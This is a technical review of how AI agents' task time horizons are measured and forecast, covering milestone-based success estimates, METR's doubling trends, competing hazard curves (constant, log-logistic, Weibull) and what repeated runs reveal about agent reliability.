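Højmark and colleagues compared the estimates with true solve rates on ten tasks of two to eight milestones, using 100 attempts at each milestone and 100 runs of each whole task. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. When a run counted as a success only if the agent submitted every milestone correctly and in order, the true rate was within the estimate's margin of error for nine tasks. When only the final answer counted, the true rate was above the margin for seven. For two of those seven, it was above by less than two percentage points, which could be chance in 100 runs. The gap was far too large to be chance in a scavenger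 hunt through computer folders, where the estimate was 39% and the true rate 79%, and in a calculation of quantities of freon gas, where the estimate was 56% and the true rate 91%.

The estimate understates the true success rate because it leaves out some ways of succeeding. Every run that passes the strict grading also passes the lenient one, but an agent may also get the right final answer by a different route or after submitting a wrong intermediate answer. Højmark and colleagues expect a larger bias in work such as debugging a big program, where an agent can fix several faults in any order.

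This bias matters when evaluators use the method to argue that an agent is very unlikely to do something dangerous. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) re-examines one of Phuong and colleagues' results, in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. Multiplying gave an upper limit on whole-task success of less than one in 2,700. Under a comparable calculation, forty failed attempts at the whole task would have supported a limit of about 9%, so the lower figure depends heavily on the milestones being the only route. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* adds that the prepared state in which an agent starts a milestone may differ from the state it would have reached by itself. Højmark and colleagues avoided that problem by starting from the agent's own successful attempts.

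### Separating the causes of a shortfall

Researchers need further controls to learn why a model falls short of the product on a chain. Hosseini and colleagues found two causes in their two-problem chains. Some models got the first problem wrong more often when a second one followed it, overlooking words such as "each" or "per month". Some also did worse on the second problem than when it appeared alone, even after solving the first correctly. Including the first problem did little harm when the second did not use its answer, so extra text was not the main difficulty there.

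Length had a larger effect in longer chains. When *R-Horizon* listed MATH500 problems one after another without links, R1-Qwen-7B still scored below the product, and adding links lowered its score considerably further. Most errors were in solving the problems, and few in the simple arithmetic of the links. Models also used too many tokens on the early problems and often stopped before answering every problem. The test can't show whether a model's error rate rises during a run unless researchers also record where the errors occur.

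Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, tried to isolate the difficulty of combining results. They used a stronger model to divide 354 mathematics problems into milestones, then tested six models on the milestones alone and on the whole problems with increasing help. Each model never solved some of the whole problems, even when given all the milestone answers, although it solved every tested milestone at least once in eight attempts. These made up 33–48% of the problems, depending on the model, or 24–37% after removing suspected grading errors. The researchers had selected problems on which one model solved the parts but failed the whole, so these shares do not apply to mathematics in general.

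Unreliable work on the milestones cannot explain those failures, because the models were given the correct milestone answers. But Wang, Ma and colleagues never tested the last step, which turns the milestone answers into the final one, because a test would have revealed the solution. On one problem, Qwen3-8B solved both milestones in all eight attempts, but when given both answers, it failed the whole problem all eight times. It may have been unable to combine results it understood, or the last step may have been hard.

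Even a chain accuracy that matches the product does not prove that the steps are independent. Suppose that chaining two problems lowers a model's accuracy on each from 80% to 70%, and that its errors tend to fall in the same runs. The model could still solve both problems 64% of the time, as the multiplication rule predicts from 80% accuracy on each problem separately. Researchers could detect the two effects by recording whether each answer in the chain is correct, but not from the chain's overall score alone.

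## From falling error rates to exponentially growing time horizons

Under the multiplication rule, an agent with a small step error rate ε has a 50% horizon of about ln(2)/ε steps. If developers keep halving the error rate at regular intervals, the horizon doubles at the same intervals. Measured time horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, but it is less clear that errors have fallen for the reasons assumed in the simple model.

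### Deriving the doubling time

Suppose again that the step error rate is a power law in training compute, ε = aC^(−α), and that compute grows by a factor of g each year. After t years the error rate is

ε(t) = ε(0) × g^(−αt)

and the horizon is

H(t) = ln(2) / ε(t) = H(0) × g^(αt)

The horizon therefore grows exponentially. Its doubling time T, in years, is the time at which g^(αT) = 2:

T = ln(2) / (α ln(g))

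The error rate halves in the same time. If compute grows fivefold a year, T is 5.2 months at α = 1 and 10.3 months at α = 0.5. Fogelson and colleagues offer this chain of reasoning as an explanation of the growth in measured horizons. Dividing the tasks more finely does not change the horizon in human time, because if every step is split in two, the error rate per step halves and the number of steps doubles.

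Sinha and colleagues work in the other direction, from steady doubling to the step reliability it requires. If the horizon starts at one step, it is 2^t steps after t doublings, and the agent needs

p = 2^(−1/2^t)

| Doublings so far | 50% horizon in steps | Step reliability needed | Gain from the latest doubling, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | – |
| 1 | 2 | 70.7% | 20.7 |
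| 2 | 4 | 84.1% | 13.4 |
| 5 | 32 | 97.9% | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 99.93% | 0.07 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 99.998% | 0.002 |

The tenth doubling adds 512 steps to the horizon, but on a test of 1,000 single steps it would raise the average number the agent gets right by less than one.

Whether such a gain is worth paying for depends on the user. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers, one who checks an agent's code every few hours and wants it to be right each time, and one who wants the agent to finish the longest task it can. The first engineer eventually gains little from a more expensive model because success on a fixed task cannot exceed 100%, while the second can keep gaining because the time horizon has no upper limit. By their estimates, an AI developer with a fixed budget, who benefits only from better hardware and methods, would advance at about 55% of the speed of the leading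 developers. If both start with the same horizon and the leaders' horizon doubles every seven months, the leaders' horizon will be about 15 times as long as the other developer's after five years. But on a task as long as the original horizon, the constant-hazard model gives success rates of 99.8% for the leaders and 97.4% for the other developer.

### METR's trend

On METR's first set of tasks, horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. When METR (2026) revised the tasks and kept the old estimates for the earliest models, the doubling time over the whole period was similar, at 196 days, although the points lay slightly further from a straight line. Growth was faster towards the end. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment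 and colleagues put it at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. They found that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

These horizons imply very low error rates. Suppose each step takes a person one minute. A one-hour horizon, about what Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had in early 2025, then means 60 steps and an error rate of 1.2% per step. A 27-hour horizon means 1,620 steps and an error rate of 0.04% per step, so step reliability would have risen by little more than one percentage point between the two.

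The two horizons come from different sets of tasks, so dividing one by the other doesn't measure growth. The later figure could not have come from the old set, because METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable on those tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that the old set has few very long tasks and that METR often had to guess how long people would need for them. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low. The 27 hours METR reported in November is close to her January forecast, though it was measured on harder tasks.

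The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons rose by 28–47% when the analysis took account of people's failed attempts. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

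An error in the time horizons changes the doubling time if it grows with task length, but not if it multiplies every horizon by the same factor. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the human times for long tasks are too short relative to those for short ones, and horizons are growing faster than the trend shows. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

Time horizons have also grown exponentially on a separate set of machine-learning problems. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates a doubling time of 4.8 months from 2023 to early 2026, not far from METR's recent figures, although its horizon of about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 is three times METR's estimate.

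On METR's scale, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where Fithian found that it rises unusually slowly. This could distort the trend, because a steadily improving agent would appear to speed up in that range. But the leading agents had already passed 30 minutes by early 2025, so the distortion cannot explain the fast growth since then.

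### The exponent that the trend requires

Horizons that double every 3.6 months grow tenfold in a year, so the step error rate must fall tenfold. Estimates of g, the yearly growth factor in the compute used to train leading models, range from about 4 to 5, and Fogelson and colleagues use 4.1. If compute alone caused the improvement, the exponent α would be ln(10)/ln(g).

| Doubling time of the horizon | Yearly growth in the horizon | α if compute grows 4.1-fold a year | α if compute grows fivefold a year |
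|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The Chinchilla exponent for language-model loss is about 0.15. If step errors fell only that fast as compute grew, horizons would double about every three years. Either errors on these tasks fall much faster with compute than loss does, or something besides compute is reducing them.

There is evidence for both. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Developers used nearly the same training methods within each family, so differences in time horizon came mostly from compute. The horizon rose roughly as compute to the power 0.454, so 4.6 times the compute doubles it. Under the constant-hazard model, that increase in compute also halves the step error rate. The Chinchilla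 exponent would require 90 times the compute for the same reduction.

The measurement has weaknesses. Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores and tested the Llama models on METR's tasks less carefully than METR usually does. The line also flattens somewhat for the largest models.

Better training methods act like extra compute, because they let a developer reach the same result with less. Fogelson and colleagues use an estimate from earlier research that these improvements multiply effective compute by 2.8 a year. Combined with 4.1-fold annual growth in actual compute, that makes effective compute grow about 11.5-fold a year. With an exponent of 0.454, horizons would double every 7.5 months. The simple chain therefore accounts well for the older trend of doubling every seven months, using inputs that do not come from that trend, but it predicts only half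 the recent speed.

Whitfill and colleagues also use the horizons to estimate the contribution of better methods. They work out how fast effective compute must have grown to produce the trend, then remove the part due to actual compute. The remainder is about 3.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 37). The same calculation with a 3.6-month doubling time gives about 40-fold a year. The remainder includes every cause of longer horizons other than compute, so it doesn't measure how fast training algorithms alone are improving. The exponent may also have changed since developers trained those two families.

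Reinforcement learning is probably one of the other causes. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, credits it with gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. It did not find a speed-up on a version of WeirdML in which models have no external tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for that test, so it could have missed one.

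Longer reasoning can also extend the horizon without a larger model. Sinha and colleagues asked models to look up numbers in a list and add them to a running total. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, failed to carry out even four steps in one turn, while DeepSeek-R1, the version that reasons before it answers, carried out more than 100. But Fogelson and colleagues point to sharply diminishing returns when agents use more computation on each of METR's tasks. Better harnesses may also account for part of what looks like a lower error rate in the model.

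### Random slips or missing abilities

The derivation works for two kinds of error. The step error rate could be the chance of a random slip on something the agent usually gets right, or the share of subtasks the agent can't do at all.

Suppose software tasks draw their subtasks at random from a large pool, and the agent can't do 2% of the subtasks in it. A task with 35 subtasks then has a 0.98^35, or 49%, chance of containing only subtasks the agent can do. Across many tasks, success falls with length exactly as it would if the agent had a 2% chance of making an error at each step. But the outcome on any particular task is fixed, so trying again doesn't help.

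When METR repeatedly ran an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If agents fail mainly because they lack certain abilities, the time a task takes a human is a rough count of the separate abilities it requires, and the error rate falls as training covers more of the abilities that tasks require. An agent will probably manage a new subtask if it has practised many similar ones, but may fail at an unfamiliar one. If the amount of training data grows exponentially over time while the error rate falls exponentially, the error rate is a power law in the amount of data.

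A small calculation shows how such a power law could arise, and why it may not be steep enough. Rank the subtasks from most to least common, and suppose that the subtask of rank k occurs with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+b)), where b is positive. Suppose also that a model learns a subtask once it has seen it a fixed number of times. With an amount of data D, it learns every subtask up to a rank proportional to D^(1/(1+b)). The share of subtasks it will meet in its work but has not learned is then

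ε ∝ D^(−b/(1+b))

The exponent b/(1+b) is less than 1 because most of any new batch of data repeats what the model has already learned. So if data grow no faster than compute, training on randomly sampled data can't produce the exponents of 1.4 to 1.6 that the recent trend would require. Developers can do better by targeting the model's weaknesses, for example with practice problems in the kinds of programming it fails at.

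This kind of practice would not necessarily help with other work. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are consistent with training that did not cover those parts of the pool, but such tasks may simply be harder. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models are improving on tasks that are difficult to score, so progress is not limited to work that a computer can check.

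### What could slow the growth

Compute may not keep growing at its present rate. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that methods improve at a rate that depends on the compute available for experiments. Under these assumptions, once growth is steady, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute for research and training, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve the horizon's. If spending stopped rising and only hardware improved, by the factor of 1.36 a year that Fogelson and colleagues use, a doubling time of 3.6 months would lengthen to about 16 months.

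Whitfill and colleagues forecast a one-month horizon in 2033, instead of the 2029 that the older trend implied. They used OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. If the flattening in their data is real, the delays are longer, and a one-week horizon would come seven years late instead of two. Growth since they wrote has been faster than either forecast assumed. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, models with a 27-hour horizon would reach a working month of about 170 hours in under ten months. The slowdown they predicted is still untested because it isn't due until about 2028.

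Reinforcement learning could also lose some of its effect. Developers can increase the compute they use for it faster than their total training compute only while it is a small part of that total. If reinforcement learning takes 10% of a developer's training compute and grows tenfold a year while the total grows fourfold, it will take up all of the training compute in two and a half years. After that, it can grow no faster than the total.

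A more basic limit would be an error rate that no amount of training removes, perhaps because some instructions are ambiguous or some tests are faulty. Call this floor ε₀. If the rest of the error rate keeps falling exponentially at a rate r, the horizon is

H(t) = ln(2) / (ε₀ + b e^(−rt))

where b is now the removable part of the error rate at the start. The horizon can never exceed ln(2)/ε₀. With one-minute steps and a floor of 0.01%, the cap is about 116 hours. An agent that starts at 27 hours, and whose removable errors fall tenfold in a year, would reach 87 hours after that year instead of 270.

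This curve is a logistic function of time, and its early part looks almost exactly like an exponential. METR rejects a logistic fit for its data because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because small changes in the early data would give very different ceilings. The absence of a slowdown therefore shows only that any ceiling is well above the horizons measured so far.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that growth is already much slower on real work. Extrapolating METR's results to September 2026 gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than such extrapolations predict.

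Part of the gap may come from tasks that no agent could complete, an objection Naam responds to. Impossible tasks have a large effect at high success rates. If 19% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at nearly 99% of the others to reach 80% overall, and under the constant-hazard model its 80% horizon would be 18 times shorter than if every task were possible. Correcting for this would shrink a 133-fold gap to about sevenfold. But a fixed share of impossible tasks would shorten every 80% horizon by the same factor, so it could not explain why OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly.

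### What could speed it up

Some forecasters expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last. If the next doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the doubling times would add up to 36 months, at which point the horizon would be infinite. In the multiplication model, this would require the step error rate to reach zero or agents to become able to repair any error they make.

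*AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in 2025, used a curve of this type. After GPT-5's release, a commenter on tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025) took the model's 80% horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against the curve, which reached four hours by the end of that year. METR likewise found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date, but it compared them only on models released up to March 2025. The doubling time has shortened since. Growth may still be accelerating, or it may have switched once to a faster exponential when developers expanded reinforcement learning. It is hard to tell which from a few years of data.

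AI now contributes to AI research, which is one reason to expect progress to keep accelerating. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the size of this effect at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the increase to AI doing research. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

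Whether faster research makes growth accelerate depends on a loop in which more capable models do more research work, this work raises total research effort, and that effort produces more capable models. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's findings show that the first link is much stronger than expected. A twofold speed-up without an obvious shortage of compute also counts against the view that extra labour is nearly useless without more experiments. Davidson still considers it plausible that a shortage of compute will slow research later, and that some better methods will emerge only from larger training runs.

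Whitfill and colleagues' main model assumes that only compute for experiments limits research, which rules out the loop, but they also give a version in which labour matters. With their estimates and 4.1-fold compute growth, horizons double about every 8.5 months if research labour grows 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's staff has. If AI made the effective workforce grow tenfold a year, the doubling time would fall to about 5.5 months. That is still slower than the recent trend, so either labour can replace compute more easily than this version allows, or reinforcement learning and longer reasoning account for much of the difference.

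## How agents' success falls as tasks get longer

A 50% time horizon is one point on the curve that relates an agent's success rate to task length. Many users need a different point, such as a company that wants an agent to succeed 99% of the time and has to know how long a task can get before success drops below that level. That length depends on the shape of the whole curve. The multiplication rule predicts that success falls exponentially with task length if the hazard is constant.

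### METR's logistic curve

METR does not assume a constant hazard. It uses logistic regression, a standard method for relating a yes-or-no outcome to a number, and the number it uses is the logarithm of human time. Alexander Barry sets out the details in a research note for METR (2026). An agent's chance of success on a task with human time t is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β is a slope that sets how quickly success falls around it. Statisticians call this curve log-logistic. An agent with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 1 would succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The horizon at any other success rate p follows from the same two numbers:

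H(p) = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

METR's published 80% horizons come from this formula. Nobody measures them separately.

### The constant-hazard proposal

In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed that a simpler curve explains the same data. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time, then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

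and the 50% horizon h is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate.

This exponential curve has one adjustable parameter, while METR's logistic curve has two, so it fixes the ratio between any two horizons. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes for the 80% horizon and 59 minutes for the 50% horizon, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given how noisy the estimates were. By eye, the exponential curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic one, better for some agents and worse for others. Ord preferred the exponential because it was simpler.

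The comparison of 0.32 with 0.25 is a weak test because METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve, so a ratio of 0.25 means only that the fitted slope was about 1. Until March 2026, METR's procedure also penalized steep slopes, which Barry describes as a mistake. The penalty made every curve a little too shallow and generally lowered the 80% horizons, so the correct ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was probably closer to Ord's prediction.

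METR also had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, too few to tell one smooth curve from another in that range. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks of one to two hours and on none of two to four hours. The logistic curve cannot fit so abrupt a drop. It put the 50% horizon at 59 minutes, although the model succeeded on most tasks of one to two hours.

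### The Weibull curve and Ord's change of view

Ord had already noticed that people did not fit the exponential curve. The people METR hired succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, their success rate would be 6% on 12-hour tasks, but it was above 20%. One possible reason is that METR's graph combines people of different ability.

The Weibull curve, the usual next step in survival analysis, allows for a slower fall by letting the hazard change with length:

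S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s is the length at which success has fallen to 37%, and k sets the shape. The hazard at length t is (k/s)(t/s)^(k−1).

- If k = 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's exponential.
- If k is above 1, the hazard rises with length. The agent is very reliable on short tasks, and its success then collapses over a narrow range of lengths.
- If k is below 1, the hazard falls with length. The agent fails more of the short tasks than an exponential with the same 50% horizon would predict, but keeps a better chance on the very long ones.

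Doubling a task's length raises the success rate to the power 2^k. An agent would therefore succeed on 25% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon if k = 1, 35% if k = 0.6, and 6% if k = 2.

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that the fitted values of the shape parameter k were between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. The human value fits the figures that had puzzled Ord, because a curve with k = 0.37 and a 50% success rate at an hour and a half gives a 22% success rate at 12 hours.

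The analysis changed Ord's mind, and in February 2026 he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably do not have a constant hazard. He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. He also observed that k had hardly changed as models improved over the years. Progress had come from changes in the other number, s, which stretches the whole curve towards longer tasks.

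Longer horizons alone would not make agents' success fall with task length the way people's does. If both had the same 50% horizon, then on a task ten times as long, people would succeed about 20% of the time and an agent with k = 0.6 about 6% of the time. On very short tasks, people would do worse than the agent. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a k closer to people's, because its 50% horizon was excellent but its 80% horizon was only average. Instead, the fit gave it a k like other agents' and an s like people's, which Ord could not explain, except perhaps as noise.

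Neither Hamilton's fits nor METR's can show that an agent becomes more reliable as it works through a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape of curve.

Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with METR's log-logistic one, which fitted slightly better. A log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 has a hazard of 1/(h + t), where h is the 50% horizon and t is the task length, so its hazard also falls as tasks get longer. On tasks four times as long as the 50% horizon, that curve and a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 both give 20% success, compared with 6% for a constant hazard. The two curves differ mainly on short tasks, where agents rarely fail and the data provide the least information about the failure rate.

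### How modelling choices change the curve

Barry's note shows how much the fitted curve depends on a few unexpected results. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but real agents occasionally fail them. Each such failure counts heavily against a steep curve, so the fitted curve is shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When Barry changed every Claude Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the model's 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better.

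Barry then fitted about a dozen alternative curves, including the Weibull. For Opus 4.6, the choice among reasonable curves changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Barry compared the curves by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and checking how well each curve predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted them best. The Weibull and the ordinary logistic curve did about equally well, so this check does not show which of those two is better either.

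Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. If METR records an hour-long task as taking 15 minutes, an agent's failure on it looks like a failure on a short task. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. In January 2026 METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The suite contained no task longer than 30 hours, so the data barely constrain the curve for very long tasks.

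To estimate the effect of the errors, Barry added extra noise to the human times, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, the correction cut the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised the 80% horizon from about 1 hour 10 minutes to 1 hour 16 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose from 0.10 to 0.17, still well below the 0.32 that a constant hazard predicts. Barry warns that the correction is very uncertain, but a constant hazard still looks like a poor description of this model's results on METR's tasks.

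### A test on Project Euler

The exponential curve did better on a different set of tasks, taken from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, analysed 3,840 attempts by AI systems on 50 of the site's recent problems. They measured the human time for each problem as the geometric mean of the five fastest correct submission times. The site starts timing when it publishes a problem, so slower submissions may include hours before a person started work.

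For each AI system, Holmes and Schmitt sorted the problems into six equal groups by how long they take humans, then calculated the average success rate in each. If the hazard is constant, the logarithm of the success rate falls in a straight line as problems get longer, starting from a success rate of 100% at zero length. Across 22 systems, the median R² for this line was 0.92, where 1 is a perfect fit. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed the line almost exactly, with an R² of 0.994 and a half-life of about four hours, but GPT-5.1 had an R² of only 0.47.

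They also let the line start at any success rate. A Weibull curve with k well below 1 drops steeply at first, so a straight line fitted to it would start below 100%. The median starting point was 106%, and 18 of the 22 were between 85% and 115%. This is some evidence against a low k on these problems, but it is weaker than it looks, because the strongest models solve nearly all the easiest problems, which keeps the start of the line near 100%.

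Claude Opus 4.6 was tested on both sets of tasks. On Project Euler, its logistic 50% horizon was 3.4 hours and its 80% horizon was between 1 and 1.35 hours. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon was therefore 0.30 to 0.40, compared with 0.10 on METR's tasks. The Project Euler ratio is rough because only three or four problems were longer than the 50% horizon. But a difference this large suggests that the shape of the curve depends on the set of tasks as well as on the agent. If so, no single value of k describes a model.

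A good exponential fit also does not show that the models fail at one of many equal steps. Holmes and Schmitt point out that a Project Euler problem typically depends on a single mathematical insight, after which there is little left to get wrong. The fits are rough. Each system has at most six points, and fewer when it solved nothing in a group, because zero has no logarithm. Changing the number of groups from five to eight raised GPT-5.4's half-life from 3.8 to 5.0 hours.

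### Forecasts of high-reliability horizons

The choice of curve matters most at high success rates. The table starts from the 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026. It gives the horizons each curve implies at higher success rates, and the time until agents could do 27-hour tasks with 99% reliability.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon | Doublings until the 99% horizon is 27 hours | Wait if horizons double every 3.6 months | Wait if they double every 7 months |
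|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 2.3 minutes | 6.1 | 1.8 years | 3.6 years |
| Log-logistic, slope 1 | 6.8 hours | 16 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 6.6 | 2.0 years | 3.9 years |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes | 1.8 seconds | 10.2 | 3.1 years | 5.9 years |

In the 2025 paper, Ord assumed a constant hazard and a seven-month doubling time, and estimated that the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years (3.6 before rounding) after the 50% horizon does. At the current rate of growth, the same calculation gives 22 months. Using the Weibull curve instead raises this to 37 months, which offsets most of the reduction from faster growth. For one-hour tasks, 99% reliability would be about five months away under a constant hazard, seven under the log-logistic curve and 20 under the Weibull.

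These waiting times depend on horizons continuing to double at the same rate and on the curve keeping its shape. Some evidence supports a stable shape. In METR's original data, the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days and the 50% horizon every 212, and k has shown little trend. But the 80% horizon was a quarter of the 50% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a tenth for Opus 4.6. METR changed its tasks and its fitting procedure between those two estimates, and noise in the human times explains part of the drop. If the rest of the drop is real, high-reliability horizons are growing more slowly than 50% horizons, and the waits will be longer.

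Small errors in the middle of the curve become large errors at high success rates. If the 50% horizon stays fixed, halving the 80% horizon divides the 99% horizon by about 10 on a log-logistic curve and about 13 on a Weibull curve. Barry's reasonable fits for Opus 4.6 already differ by a factor of 2 in their 80% horizons. Raising k from 0.6 to 0.9, which stays within Hamilton's range for leading models, lengthens the 99% horizon in the table from 1.4 minutes to 15 minutes.

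Ord reports that the fitted Weibull curves give a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the fitted log-logistic curves do. If the two kinds of curve agreed on both the 50% and the 80% horizon, their 99% horizons would differ only two- or threefold, so the fits must also disagree at lower success rates. Ord slightly favours the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

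None of the three curves allows for failures unrelated to task length. One of Barry's alternatives does, by giving every task, however short, a 0.5% chance of failure. With a slope of 1, this halves the 99% horizon in the table to about 8 minutes. The 99.9% horizon disappears because the agent can't reach that success rate on even the shortest tasks. Faulty tasks or scoring programs would have the same effect on a benchmark.

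The 99% horizons in the table also fall in or just below the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises with the time a task takes humans. In their analysis, flexible curves that allow for this flat stretch predicted held-out results better than a logistic curve with a shared slope on all 12 measures. If success barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes, a slight change in the agent's reliability, or in the success rate a user requires, could move the horizon from one end of the range to the other.

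At an 80% success rate, the three curves give horizons that differ by only about a factor of two, so the choice of curve cannot explain the much shorter horizons that companies report for their own work. Naam estimated METR-style 80% horizons for particular models from their scores on a broader capability index. These estimates were 33 times OpenAI's estimate for its internal work and 41 times Google's. Differences between benchmark tasks and everyday work are a more likely cause.

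Measuring 99% reliability directly would take far more tasks than METR has. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time, an agent would have to complete at least 299 separate tasks of about the same length without a failure. METR's suite has about 230 tasks, ranging from seconds to more than 20 hours.

Pranay Mahendrakar's *Three Hazards Under One Horizon* (October 2026) argues that the trend in 50% horizons barely depends on which account of failure is right, but that every high-reliability forecast depends on it. On this view, the constant-hazard, degrading-step and log-logistic accounts need not conflict, because they describe different levels of the same data. According to Zhao, Mahendrakar recommends that evaluators run agents repeatedly on each task and report how success rates vary across tasks.

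## Tasks of unequal difficulty and what repeated runs reveal

An agent's average success rate can fall with task length as if its hazard were declining, even when each task has a constant hazard. Suppose half of all tasks have a hazard of 0.2 per hour and the other half a hazard of 2 per hour, whatever their length. On one-hour tasks, the agent succeeds on 82% of the easy half and 14% of the hard half, an average of 48%. On two-hour tasks, it succeeds on 67% and 2%, an average of 34%. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, doubling the length would square the success rate, and 48% would become 23%.

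Beyond an hour or so, the agent has few successes on the hard tasks, so the average falls almost as slowly as success on the easy tasks does. Calculating the hazard from the average curve gives 1.1 per hour at the start, 0.46 at one hour and 0.25 at two hours, although no task's hazard changes. A Weibull curve through the two averages has a shape parameter k of 0.53, which looks like a steeply falling hazard.

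Vaupel and colleagues analysed this effect in human mortality in 1979, where frail people tend to die first and leave a more robust population. In a footnote to the 2025 paper that proposed a constant hazard for AI agents, Ord noted that if some tasks are easier than others per minute of human time, the hazard will seem to fall across the whole set of tasks even if it is constant within each one. In 2026 he nevertheless took the low fitted values of k as evidence that hazards decline as a task goes on.

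### What a second run adds

Running each task more than once can distinguish between explanations that predict the same score from a single run. For example, one agent might always solve half of all one-hour tasks and never solve the rest, while another has a 50% chance of success on every attempt at any of them. Both would score about 50% on a benchmark that runs each task once. If the benchmark runs each task twice, the first agent succeeds both times on 50% of tasks, and the second on about 25%.

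A user can learn which tasks the first agent can handle by trying each one once, but a success by the second agent doesn't make its next attempt any more likely to succeed. The agent in the example with two hazards lies in between. After it succeeds at a one-hour task, its chance of succeeding at the same task again rises from 48% to 72%, because the task is probably one of the easy ones.

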